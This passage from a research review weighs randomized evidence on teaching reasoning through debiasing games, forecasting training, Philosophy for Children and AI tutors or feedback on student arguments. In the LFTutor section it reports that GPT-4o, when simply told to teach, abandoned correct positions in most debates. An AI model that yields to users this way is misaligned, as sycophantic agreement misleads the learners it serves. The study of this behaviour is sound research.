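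Participants were randomly assigned to play the game or watch the video, but there was no untrained control group, so some of the improvement could come from taking similar tests two or three times. On the test of bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others, people may also have learned which answer sounds modest. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable. The game did better at follow-up in the first experiment, but its lead in the second could be due to chance. The game also took twice as long as the video, so its advantage may not be due entirely to feedback and practice.

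Morewedge and colleagues tested confirmation bias in six ways, only three of which the game had taught. Eight weeks later, players still did better on the other three than they had before training, which is some evidence that they had learned more than how to answer particular questions. In the first experiment, people who had watched the video scored higher than players on an immediate test of telling biases apart (69 out of 100, against 59), but their own answers remained more biased than the players'.

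### A business case with no reminder

In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested the first game at HEC Paris, a business school. Nearly all the students in three graduate programmes signed up for a free session to improve their "managerial decision making". They also worked through a business case in a separate class with different staff, without knowing it was connected to the game. Students who hadn't yet played the game when they did the case served as the comparison group.

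In the case, a racing team must decide whether to enter a race despite a risk of engine failure. The payoffs favour racing if failure is unlikely. A graph of the temperatures at which engines failed shows no clear pattern on its own. Students must compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine will almost certainly fail at the temperature on race day. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after lifting off in cold weather.

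The game had taught the same lesson in other forms, none of which involved engines or a pair of graphs. For example, if a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour turns out well, you can test whether the honey mattered by baking another with sugar instead and changing nothing else.

Of the 182 students who had played the game, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who hadn't played it. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 25 points. The accepted manuscript gave the relative reduction as 29 percent, but the abstract of the journal version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gives 19 percent, which matches the figures (13.4 / 72.2 = 0.19).

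Because students picked their own sessions, more careful ones may have signed up earlier. The trained students did score slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, though the game itself could have caused that. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. They also compared only the 94 students who played within three days before or after the case. These students should have been more alike, and the gap between the trained and untrained was larger, at 48 percent against 73.

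Whether the effect lasts is less clear. Among the 57 students who had played 43 to 52 days before the case, 63.2 percent chose to race, which is not significantly worse than the 56.8 percent among those who had played within 11 days. But it is only 9 points better than the untrained students' result, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points, so this group alone can't show that the benefit lasted six weeks.

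The game may also have made students more cautious in general. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, and withdrawing from the race is the cautious choice. Sellier and colleagues analysed the students' written reasons and concluded that trained students did better because they tested the evidence in a less one-sided way. A second case, in which the evidence favoured the bolder option, would help show which explanation is right.

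The class also provides an untrained comparison for two of the biases in the original experiment. Among the 225 students who answered both questionnaires, the game's effect sizes were 0.53 for seeing oneself as less biased than others and 0.63 for explaining behaviour by character. These are better measures of the game's effect than the larger before-and-after figures, although they are also weakened by students having chosen their own sessions.

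### Forecasting tournaments

IARPA, the intelligence research agency that funded the debiasing games, also sponsored forecasting tournaments beginning in 2011. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. One group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to a short training module. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes 743 of the project's forecasters, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in two years. They were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, so they may resemble trainee researchers more than the general public does.

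The tournaments scored forecasts with the Brier score. As *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* explains, it adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, counting an outcome as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. One question was whether Bashar al-Assad would lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gave this a probability of 20 percent, and so gave 80 percent to his staying. He stayed, which makes the score

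(0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08

If he had gone, the score would have been (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and anyone who always says 50 percent gets 0.50. Forecasters also score better on average when they are honest about their uncertainty. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.42, while one who says 100 percent can expect 0.60.

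In the first year the project tried two kinds of training. One taught scenario building, which Collins's *Better forecasting* says included examining assumptions, identifying what drives events, and considering best and worst cases. The other taught probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) says it covered common biases, averaging several estimates, and using reference classes, which are sets of similar past cases. For example, a forecaster estimating whether a president will lose office within a year can start from how often presidents in similar positions have lost office.

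The module later became "CHAMPS KNOW", an acronym for advice that included using comparison classes, updating forecasts and reviewing past mistakes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent relative to the control group, in tournaments held over four years. The project provided training each year, so this doesn't show that the effect of one lesson lasted four years, but the benefit did extend to forecasts people made long after finishing the module.

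This improvement is modest. If untrained forecasters averaged a score of 0.40, a 10 percent improvement would lower it to 0.36. On a yes-or-no question, that is the difference between assigning a probability of 55 percent and 58 percent to what actually happens. Still, it is a good result for an hour of training, and the outcomes were real events that the trainers had no part in choosing.

The control group also made forecasts and received scores, so practice alone can't explain the trained group's advantage. Practice may still have mattered if the training helped people learn more from their scores. Nobody knows which parts of the advice improved the forecasts, and Chang and colleagues call for experiments that test them separately. The 2014 analysis found that two things helped besides training, which were letting forecasters discuss their reasons in teams and putting the top 2 percent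 together.

### Dependence on right answers

All of these studies needed correct answers to measure improvement. A coder could tell whether someone had used the law of large numbers correctly, the racing team should have withdrawn, and anyone could look up the outcomes of the tournament questions. In the game and the tournaments, people also used the answers as feedback, which Morewedge and colleagues list among the conditions for becoming expert in a field.

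For some questions, Lehman and colleagues counted an answer as right if experts would endorse it. They had discussed many of the questions with statisticians and with philosophers who study knowledge. Teachers have no comparable consensus for marking answers about whether training would give an AI system a goal of its own. Trainees can still learn to ask what evidence would count against their view, but they may have to judge many such arguments before they find out whether they were right about the first.

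## Randomized trials of Philosophy for Children in schools

Pupils in Philosophy for Children (P4C) practise reasoning about questions with no set answer, such as "What is kindness?" The American philosopher Matthew Lipman started the programme in New Jersey around 1970 to teach children to think for themselves, and schools in some 60 countries now use a version of it. Two large randomized trials in England mainly tested whether it improves reading and maths results. Smaller studies in Scotland and Texas tested reasoning more directly.

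### A session step by step

Lipman's classes discussed philosophical novels written for the purpose. SAPERE, the charity that trains British teachers in P4C, uses stories, pictures and short films instead. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015), in *Philosophy for Children*, describe its sessions in ten steps. In this invented example, the class has heard a story about a boy who keeps a wild bird in a cage:

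1. The pupils and teacher sit in a circle and agree on rules for the discussion.
2. The teacher reads the story.
3. Everyone thinks in silence for a minute, then talks to a partner.
4. Small groups each write a question that calls for judgment, not just a fact.
5. The groups present their questions, and the class clarifies and compares them.
6. The class votes for one, such as "Is it OK to deprive someone of their freedom?"
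7. Pupils share their first thoughts.
8. They build on or challenge each other's views, always giving reasons. One says the cage is fine because the bird gets food. Another replies that prisoners get food too, and the teacher asks whether the two cases differ.
9. Each pupil sums up their view, which may have changed.
10. The class discusses what went well and what to improve.

Pupils practise reasoning mostly in step 8, where the teacher prompts them to look for evidence and counterexamples, question assumptions, and say whether they mean "all" or only "some". The teacher also tries to show that they are willing to give up an opinion when someone has a good argument against it. Pupils hear objections from their classmates, but nobody can tell them whether their conclusion was correct.

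### The first English trial

The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in English schools, paid for the first large trial of Philosophy for Children (P4C), which Gorard and colleagues evaluated. They randomly assigned 22 of 48 volunteer primary schools to start P4C in January 2013 and the other 26 to wait. The schools had 3,159 pupils in the two year groups tested, aged about 8 to 10. At least a quarter of each school's pupils were, or had recently been, eligible for free school meals, a common marker of low family income. Teachers had two days of training, and most schools then held one session a week, usually in place of a literacy lesson.

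Gorard and colleagues compared the progress of 1,529 pupils in the older year group between the national tests at ages 7 and 11. Pupils in the P4C schools progressed more in reading (an effect size of 0.12) and maths (0.10), which the EEF translates into about two months of extra progress. Progress in writing hardly differed (0.03). The effects were larger among pupils eligible for free school meals (0.29 for reading and 0.20 for maths).

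Both year groups also took the Cognitive Abilities Test (CAT), which covers verbal, non-verbal, quantitative and spatial reasoning. The overall effect was 0.07, which Gorard and colleagues thought too small to attribute confidently to P4C. The effect was 0.14 for the older pupils and zero for the younger ones. These effect sizes are scaled by the spread of pupils' gains. Using the spread of their scores instead would reduce the overall effect to about 0.05.

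### Chance and regression to the mean

The reading and maths results attracted newspaper coverage and then criticism. Andrew Old, a maths teacher, objected that the results might be due to chance because Gorard and colleagues had not tested them for statistical significance. According to Camden's *EEF defends philosophy report*, the EEF replied that its evaluators use various statistical methods and that it had rated the trial's security as only moderate, three out of five.

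A rough calculation supports Old. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar results, so 32 pupils from one school provide less information than 32 from different schools. The usual correction divides the number of pupils by

1 + (pupils per school − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

The intra-cluster correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. Gorard and colleagues assumed a value of 0.2 when planning the trial. Dividing the 1,529 pupils by 1 + 31 × 0.2 = 7.2 makes them equivalent to about 212 independent pupils, which gives a margin of error of about 0.27. Schools may differ less in progress than in scores, but even a correlation of 0.05 would give a margin of 0.16. The effects of 0.12 and 0.10 are smaller than both margins.

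Inglis (2015), in *Does teaching philosophy to children improve their reading, writing and mathematics achievement?*, pointed to another problem, regression to the mean. The P4C group had started behind, perhaps partly through bad luck, so it would tend to catch up without any help. Inglis concluded that the results were just what one would expect if P4C did nothing.

If P4C had no effect, the gap at age 11 should be about r times the gap at age 7, where r is the correlation between the two tests. The published spread of pupils' gains implies that r is about 0.6 for reading, 0.65 for writing and 0.7 for maths.

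| Subject | P4C group behind at age 7 | P4C group behind at age 11 | Reported effect | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Writing | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Maths | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Regression to the mean could therefore explain half or more of the reported gains, and chance could easily explain the rest. Correcting for regression to the mean reduces the reading effect among pupils eligible for free school meals from 0.29 to about 0.14. This correction may be too strong, because a school's average is usually more stable than one child's score.

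Gorard and colleagues answered both objections in a journal article, *Can 'Philosophy for Children' improve primary school attainment?* To address chance, they calculated that it would take 91 extra pupils with contrary results to cancel the reading effect and 76 to cancel the maths effect. But each number is only the effect size multiplied by the 757 pupils in the smaller group (0.12 × 757 = 91 for reading). The calculation leaves out how pupils were grouped in schools, which is the main reason the estimate is uncertain.

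They replied that the starting gap was too small for regression to the mean to matter, and that the gain on the CAT came entirely from pupils who had started in the higher-scoring half. This is a reasonable defence of the CAT result, where the P4C group began only 0.07 standard deviations behind, but Inglis's criticism was about reading and maths, where the gap was more than twice as large.

### The larger follow-up

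The EEF then paid for a second trial with four times as many schools. Camden reported in *EEF hands out £1m for second pilot of controversial philosophy programme* that the grant was £1.2 million, and quoted the education consultant David Didau, who called the grant a waste of public money. The National Foundation for Educational Research, an independent research body, randomly assigned 75 schools to P4C and 123 to carry on as usual. The main outcome was the 2019 reading score of 11-year-olds who had been eligible for free school meals, the group that seemed to have gained most in the first trial.

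*Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) found no evidence of an effect on reading or maths, either for these pupils or the whole year group. The EEF gave this result its highest security rating.

Roy and Rennie (2017), in *Statistical Analysis Plan for Philosophy for Children*, designed the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.125 on the main outcome, which implies a margin of error of about 0.09. If the trial was as precise as planned, a result near zero rules out an average effect near 0.29.

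One explanation for the result is poor delivery. The Education Endowment Foundation reports that after two years, 35 of the 75 schools were not running P4C at the expected level, and that six of these had never started. The other 29 may still have done a fair amount of philosophy. SAPERE gives schools bronze, silver and gold awards, and it expected them to have bronze and meet half the criteria for silver by summer 2019, so a school with only a bronze award counted as falling short.

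But if P4C did nothing in all 35 schools, the average effect across the 75 schools would be 40/75 of the effect in the other 40. Dividing by 40/75 to correct for this leaves an estimate of zero unchanged but widens the margin of error from 0.09 to 0.17. Poor delivery could therefore hide an effect of 0.14, the corrected figure from the first trial, but not one of 0.29. If only the six schools that never started got no benefit, the margin is about 0.10.

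Comparing the 40 schools that delivered P4C well with the schools that carried on as usual would not be a fair test of the programme. Some schools fell behind because their head teacher left or other priorities took over, and these schools might have had worse results anyway. The second trial also gave schools at least as much support as the first, including an extra day of training for all staff, four days for two lead teachers, and seven days of coaching in school. If nearly half the schools fall short even with this support, the average across all schools is the right guide for anyone deciding whether to pay for the programme.

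### What teachers saw

Most teachers thought P4C had worked. In the second trial, 96 percent of teachers in P4C schools said that pupils had more respect for other people's opinions, 93 percent that they expressed their views more clearly, and 91 percent that they had become better at questioning and reasoning.

However, pupils in the P4C schools rated themselves no higher than pupils in the other schools did. The pupils rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about being good at explaining their ideas and one about being able to work with people who disagree with them. Roy and Rennie chose these items because earlier research suggested that these items best matched the aims of P4C, but the EEF acknowledges that single items may not capture such complex skills. Two years of hearing good explanations may also have made pupils judge their own more harshly.

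The teachers' answers could overstate the programme's effect. The teachers knew which programme they were judging and had put work into it, and their pupils would have matured in two years without it. The teachers may still have been right about what they saw, since they watched pupils talk in the discussions where the pupils had practised. Improvement there would be near transfer, which the national tests and the two statements might not pick up.

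A small study by the Philosophy Foundation, a British charity, and King's College London counted how often pupils successfully used thinking skills in such discussions. Emma Worley gives the results in a comment on *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids* (2021), a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Over 12 weeks, the count rose from 20.75 to 26.25 in classes that only held discussions, and from 24 to 39.25 in classes where the teacher also taught the skills explicitly. This suggests that discussion works better with explicit teaching, at least for skills used in the same kind of discussion.

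Gorard and two colleagues also looked for broader benefits, such as confidence and relationships with classmates. They compared over 1,000 P4C pupils with more than 1,600 similar pupils, without random assignment. The Nuffield Foundation's *Non-cognitive impacts of philosophy for children* reports a small positive difference, but little of it seemed to be due to P4C after the researchers adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and first answers.

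### School results and reasoning

Philosophy might improve children's maths because better reasoners learn more in every lesson. Even if this is true, the second trial could have missed an improvement in reasoning. If P4C raised reasoning by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of reasoning added 0.3 standard deviations to reading scores (both invented figures), reading would rise by only 0.06 standard deviations, which is within the trial's margin of error. The trial had no reasoning test that could have detected the larger change directly.

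Even a clear gain in reading would not have shown that reasoning had improved, because P4C also gives children practice in listening and speaking, new vocabulary, and perhaps more confidence in class, all of which could help them read.

In the first trial, pupils eligible for free school meals made the largest gains in reading and maths but none on the CAT (−0.02), while the other pupils gained 0.15 on the CAT. If better reasoning had raised school results, the same pupils should have improved on both kinds of test.

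### Reasoning tests in Scotland and Texas

Lipman ran the first evaluation himself, with 20 children in his class and 20 in the comparison group, and reported gains in logical reasoning and reading. Several later studies used the New Jersey Test of Reasoning Skills, which was designed to test what the programme teaches and so probably favours pupils who have taken P4C. The CAT is a fairer test because its designers had no connection with P4C, but it mostly measures how well children find patterns and relationships rather than how well they judge arguments.

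The best-known study that used the CAT took place in Clackmannanshire, Scotland. In Topping and Trickey's *Collaborative philosophical enquiry for school children* (2007), 105 ten-year-olds had an hour of philosophy a week for 16 months, while 72 others had ordinary lessons. The philosophy pupils improved on the verbal, non-verbal and quantitative parts of the test, while the others did not improve on any of them. *Explorations of the mind*, an article in the education magazine Tes, puts the gain at 6.5 IQ points. Gorard and colleagues give the effect size as 0.7, ten times the effect they found in England.

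Accounts of how the groups were formed conflict. Topping and Trickey describe the philosophy pupils as randomly selected, but Quillette (2018), an online magazine, reports that only schools with room in their timetable could join the first phase, so the assignment was not fully random. The pupils also came from only seven classes. With 25 pupils per class and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.2, the 177 pupils provide about as much information as 30 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 0.7, as large as the effect, though adjusting for pupils' initial scores would reduce it. One or two unusually good teachers could have produced much of the difference.

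Two years later, after the children had moved to secondary school and had no further philosophy lessons, Topping and Trickey retested 71 of the philosophy group and 44 of the others. *Collaborative philosophical inquiry for schoolchildren* (2007) reports that the philosophy pupils had kept their gains. But if something other than philosophy caused the original difference between the classes, its effect could also have lasted.

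Fair, Haas and colleagues (2015), in *Socrates in the schools from Scotland to Texas*, repeated the study in a Texas middle school and called it a randomized trial. On the morning of the training, they randomly chose which language arts teachers would take part. Pupils were not assigned individually, so the real sample was the school's language arts teachers, probably only a handful. These are the average scores of the seventh graders whom Fair and colleagues' three-year follow-up, *Socrates in the schools*, could trace:

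| Group | Before | After 22–26 weeks | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (133 pupils) | 100.1 | 117.3 | 122.5 |
| Comparison (50 pupils) | 89.6 | 92.4 | 100.3 |

The philosophy pupils began 10.5 points ahead, about a third of a standard deviation, so the random choice of teachers had not produced equal groups. In the first year, they gained 14.4 points more than the other pupils, an effect size of about 0.44. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it would have narrowed their lead, but stronger classes may learn faster. After three years, the difference in gains was 11.8 points, an effect size of 0.36. Fair and colleagues write that the gains had not faded, and the drop from 14.4 to 11.8 points is small enough that it could be due to chance.

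Eighth graders at the school did not benefit. Their teachers started late and held sessions for only 4 to 10 weeks, which Fair and colleagues think was too short. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign the length of the programme, and teachers who start late may also be less keen, which could explain the result too.

The studies also differ in which pupils benefited. In Scotland, the pupils with the highest initial scores gained least, while in England the higher-scoring half made all the gains. Patterns that reverse from one study to the next are probably due to chance.

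### A meta-analysis without the large trials

*The Effects of Philosophy for Children on Children's Cognitive Development* (2025) pools 33 studies with 4,568 participants and gives an average effect of 0.59. It was 0.66 for critical thinking and 0.56 for reasoning, but the effect on reading comprehension was small and not significant.

These averages are probably too high. The meta-analysis leaves out both large English trials. The first alone tested 2,821 pupils on the CAT, more than half as many as all 33 included studies combined, and found an effect of 0.07. The meta-analysis's average of 0.51 for general cognitive ability comes from four papers about two groups of children, one in Scotland and one in Texas. Three other studies, with 1,347 participants in total, had no comparison group, although the stated rules required one. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, as they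 would under publication bias.

Only four of the 33 studies count as randomized. Two of them are from Texas, and the largest had 275 pupils. Ventista (2019), in *An Evaluation of the 'Philosophy for Children' programme*, tested critical thinking directly in one of the larger studies, but without random assignment. The study compared pupils at 17 English primary schools over a school year, with sessions of only half an hour a week. The meta-analysis lists its results among those that were inconclusive or not significant. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, review P4C alongside philosophy at university and call for more data on both.

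## Randomized trials of language model tutors and automated feedback

In a P4C session, one teacher responds to a whole class and can give most pupils' arguments only a few seconds of attention. At Princeton, three instructors commented in detail on fifteen students' argument maps, which few schools could afford. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can comment on every student's work within seconds. In several randomized trials, these comments improved the essay the student was working on. Fewer trials have tested whether students reason better later, when working without the model.

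### How a program can teach argument

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of tutors built on large language models (LLMs), describes tutoring as a loop. The tutor estimates what the learner understands, uses the estimate to choose a question, hint or explanation, and treats the learner's next attempt as new evidence.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built a tutor of this kind, called LFTutor, on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. Suppose a student thinks a politician is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals. In the terms of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, the claim is that the politician is unfit, and the grounds are the friend's scandals. The warrant is the unstated assumption linking them, that a friend's scandals reflect on the politician. LFTutor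 handles each of the student's replies in four steps:

1. It compares the reply with a stored list of points already in dispute. If the student is only repeating an old example, it asks for a new argument.
2. It checks whether the student wants an explanation, has given no evidence, has left out the warrant, or has a complete argument with a flaw in it.
3. It picks one of these problems, in that order of priority, and drafts a response. Here the student has evidence but no warrant, so the program might ask how the friend's behaviour ever affected the politician's work.
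4. A second model checks that the draft does what step 3 required. If it doesn't, the program rewrites it.

Without such steps, language models tend to agree too easily. When Shi and colleagues simply told GPT-4o to teach a simulated student about a fallacy, it gave up its position in 91 percent of the debates, compared with 12 percent for LFTutor. Twenty people who debated both versions rated LFTutor more helpful (4.15 out of 5, against 3.35), but nobody tested whether they became better at spotting fallacies. LFTutor also assumes that the text contains a fallacy. A tutor that rarely gives way might therefore defend the wrong side of a question that experts still dispute.

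Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only 20 had a tutor that explicitly estimated what the learner knew. In 14 of those, the tutor used the estimate to choose what to do next.

### Practice with help, tests without it

An essay written with help reflects the helper's reasoning as well as the student's. To find out what the student has learned, researchers have to set a new task without help.

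Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested tutors based on GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students. Some students practised with a tutor that worked like an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that had safeguards, such as giving hints instead of answers, and some with only a textbook and notes. When the tutors were taken away, students who had used the plain version scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group. They seem to have let the chatbot do work they would have learned from. The safeguards removed most of the harm, but students who used that version still learned no more than the textbook group.

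Studies of writing with AI often measure only the work students produce with its help. Oregon State University's *AI in education* describes an experiment in which 117 Chinese students wrote an essay in English. Those who had ChatGPT wrote the best essays, better even than those who had a human writing coach. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) summarises an experiment with over 1,000 students at Bocconi University. Access to ChatGPT made their work on an assignment better and more coherent, and training in causal reasoning improved it in a different way. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and helped run the study. Neither experiment's result shows how well the students would argue without ChatGPT.

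A tutor can help more if it makes students correct their own mistakes. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, recruited 400 American adults who couldn't write a simple equation for the dimensions of a fenced field. They practised on three similar problems, and the researchers randomly assigned what they saw after each answer:

- the correct equation
- the equation with a standard explanation
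- that explanation plus a comment on their own mistake, written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash
- a conversation in which the same model asked questions until they found the answer

People in the last group resolved 64 percent of their errors during the conversation. On later questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the groups that read explanations, but they did no better on a challenge question. Comments on a person's own mistake were no more useful than the standard explanation. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the conversations would add nothing. However, the conversations nearly doubled the length of the session, and the extra practice may explain the gain. The test also took place in the same session, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted.

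The tutor in that experiment stepped in after every error, but Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the teaching website Khan Academy, mostly waits for students to ask for help. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomized trial by Oreopoulos and Low in 18 middle schools, where students used Khanmigo in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with Khan Academy practice without AI and well below the usual effect of human tutoring.

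### Four kinds of feedback on scientific arguments

The largest trial of feedback on arguments, *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026), included 1,176 first-year students in 48 sections of biology, chemistry and physics courses at four universities. Ates randomly assigned whole sections and accounted for this in the analysis.

Three times over six weeks, students drafted an argument of 350 to 500 words, received feedback and revised it. One group got comments from two classmates. A second got comments from GPT-5, which was told to point out weaknesses and missing evidence but not to rewrite the text. A third assessed their own drafts before seeing GPT-5's comments. The fourth, "hybrid" group assessed their own drafts, read comments from classmates and then from GPT-5, and wrote a short memo on which suggestions they had accepted or rejected.

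Markers gave 1 to 4 points each for an argument's claim, evidence, reasoning, and treatment of limitations or alternative explanations, so totals ranged from 4 to 16. In week 10, about two weeks after the last revision, students wrote about a new topic under supervision, without AI or internet access.

| Feedback | Average gain from draft to revision | Test of science concepts (standard deviations) | New argument without AI |
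|---|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 2.84 | −0.08 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 | 3.41 | 0.01 | 11.46 |
| Self-assessment, then GPT-5 | 4.07 | 0.19 | 12.61 |
| Hybrid | 4.31 | 0.26 | 12.88 |

Direct AI feedback improved students' revisions by 0.57 points more than classmates' feedback did (an effect size of 0.25). On the later task, the direct AI group scored 0.36 points lower than the classmates group, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so these students had lost their advantage and may even have learned slightly less. Students who had assessed their own drafts first scored 1.15 points higher on that task than the direct AI group (an effect size of 0.39) and 0.79 points higher than the classmates group (0.27).

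This is better evidence of learning than most trials provide, because the students had a new topic and no help. But they still knew they had to write a scientific argument, and the markers used the same four criteria as in the lessons, so the test measures fairly near transfer.

The trial can't show how much GPT-5 contributed to the two better results, because no group assessed its own drafts without getting AI feedback afterwards. Self-assessment alone might have produced the same gain, since it makes students practise the judgment that the test requires. The third and fourth groups also spent more time on the exercise, as Ates acknowledges.

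Ates attributes part of their advantage to students making better use of feedback. But the index of feedback use counted revisions that followed from any source available to the student, including the student's own self-assessment and memo. Students in those two groups had more sources, which could have raised their scores on the index even if they were no better at using comments.

### AI suggestions for teaching assistants

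In a trial at the University of Michigan, Lu, Ju and colleagues (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 2026) gave 11 teaching assistants FeedbackWriter, a program that used GPT-4o to suggest comments on economics essays. For each item on the marking scheme, the program highlighted the relevant sentences, assessed whether the student had covered the point, and drafted a comment. For a student who had discussed only oat milk, for example, it drafted a question about how consumers choose between almond milk and the alternatives. The assistants could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, and students saw only the feedback the assistants sent.

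The course had 354 students. Some assistants and their sections had the suggestions for the first essay and the others had them for the second, so every assistant worked both with and without them. Between draft and revision, students' scores rose from 47 to 69 percent with the suggestions and from 50 to 67 percent without them.

After adjusting for first drafts and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate the advantage at 5 percentage points and report an effect size of 0.50. Final scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, so the effect is 5 / 17 = 0.29 on the scale used for most other studies. An effect of 0.29 would move an average student to about the 61st percentile, rather than the roughly 70th percentile that 0.50 would imply.

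GPT-4o also marked the essays, using the same marking scheme. If it misapplied an item, students could have gained marks by following its mistaken suggestions. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with 85 percent of its judgments, but its errors could still have favoured one group.

The day after handing in their revisions, students could take a test on the economics they had written about. Human graders marked the tests without knowing which feedback each student had received. The average score was 59 percent with AI suggestions and 56 percent without. But scores on the second test were about 35 points lower than on the first. The second test made up 59 percent of the tests taken by the group without suggestions and 49 percent of those taken by the other group, which alone would produce a gap of about 3 points. After adjustment, Lu and colleagues found no difference.

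One explanation is that a single revision gives students little practice with each idea. A student can answer a comment about almond milk by adding a sentence, without learning to look for substitutes the next time a market changes.

### AI feedback compared with a teacher's

In *Teacher, peer, or AI?*, Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues (2025) had 90 students at the University of Zurich revise an essay about evaluating a school. They randomly assigned each student to receive feedback from a teacher, a classmate or a GPT-4 system with access to the course materials, and didn't tell students which they had received. Teachers spent about half an hour on each essay.

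Students improved their essays whether feedback came from AI, a teacher or classmates, but the AI group improved least overall. After adjustment for first drafts, its revisions scored 2.59 out of 4 for argument, compared with 3.04 for the teacher group. Weidlich and colleagues report an effect size of 0.82 for this difference, but dividing it by the standard deviation of the revised scores, 1.05, gives 0.43. The difference in argument scores between the AI and classmate groups could be due to chance, and content quality didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

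Students still rated the AI feedback as fairer than the teachers' (8.5 out of 10, against 6.7). A programme that chose its feedback by how much trainees liked it might therefore pick the less effective kind.

Farrokhnia, Latifi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, compared three kinds of feedback on the argumentative essays of 70 graduate students. One group received a teacher's comments, and the other two received AI comments, one from a simple prompt and the other from a prompt that told the model to reason step by step. Comments from the step-by-step prompt scored highest on a scheme based on Toulmin's model, but the students' revisions improved about equally in all three groups. A comparison between any two groups includes only about 47 students, so its margin of error is nearly 0.6 standard deviations, though adjusting for first drafts would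 reduce it. The trial therefore can't rule out a teacher advantage as large as the one in Zurich.

The benefit of AI feedback may also depend on how well students already write. Jansen, Pünjer and colleagues (2026), in *AI feedback effects on argumentative writing*, gave 801 secondary students either AI feedback or prompts to review their own work. Weaker writers benefited more from the AI feedback, while stronger writers benefited more from the prompts. This may be because weaker writers can't yet see what is wrong with their drafts. Trainee researchers probably resemble the stronger writers, although most are older than the students in this trial.

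### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they compared AI feedback with different things. These are the effect sizes, where a positive number favours AI:

| Trial | Feedback tested | Compared with | Revised work | Later test without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ates | GPT-5 | Classmates | 0.25 | −0.12 (could be chance) |
| Ates | Self-assessment, then GPT-5 | Classmates | 0.54 | 0.27 |
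| Lu and colleagues | Assistants with GPT-4o | Assistants alone | 0.29 | About 0 |
| Weidlich and colleagues | GPT-4 | Teachers | −0.43 (argument) | None |
| Farrokhnia and colleagues | AI with two kinds of prompt | A teacher | About 0 | None |

A first-year student's comments are easier to improve on than those of a teacher who spends half an hour on an essay. The amount of feedback also differed. At Michigan, assistants wrote an average of 286 words per essay with AI suggestions and 157 without. In Zurich everyone filled in the same short template, so the AI could not help by commenting on more points. Much of its advantage elsewhere may come from covering more points rather than making more insightful ones.

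GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are all several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the teachers' advantage in Zurich may no longer hold. But better models would not necessarily get students to judge their drafts for themselves, which seems to be what helped in Ates's trial. The more complete and reliable the comments are, the less reason students have to do so.

### Marking arguments automatically

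An expert took more than 13 hours to check 60 of the Michigan essays, so marking essays with a language model could save a lot of time.

One method is to have the model judge one feature of an essay at a time. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), the researchers prompt the model to quote or paraphrase a relevant passage before choosing a label for each feature, which makes it easier for a person to check the label against the essay. They run the prompt three times and keep the most common label.

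*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) argues that judging an argument means judging whether its reasoning is coherent, not how well it reads. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies of automated marking and found that most concentrated on language and rhetoric, while few covered logical strength or the handling of opposing views. Models agreed well with human markers on several features, but agreement on style is little evidence that a model can tell a sound argument from a fluent one. The models' marks could also change with the wording of the prompt or the student's proficiency.

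Newer models may not improve marking much if the main problem is the marking scheme. On the Michigan essays, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the expert on about 86 percent of items, only one percentage point more than GPT-4o. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from vague items. When a scheme required "a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution", one teaching assistant wanted an explanation of why the solution would work, while another only wanted the student to name a solution.

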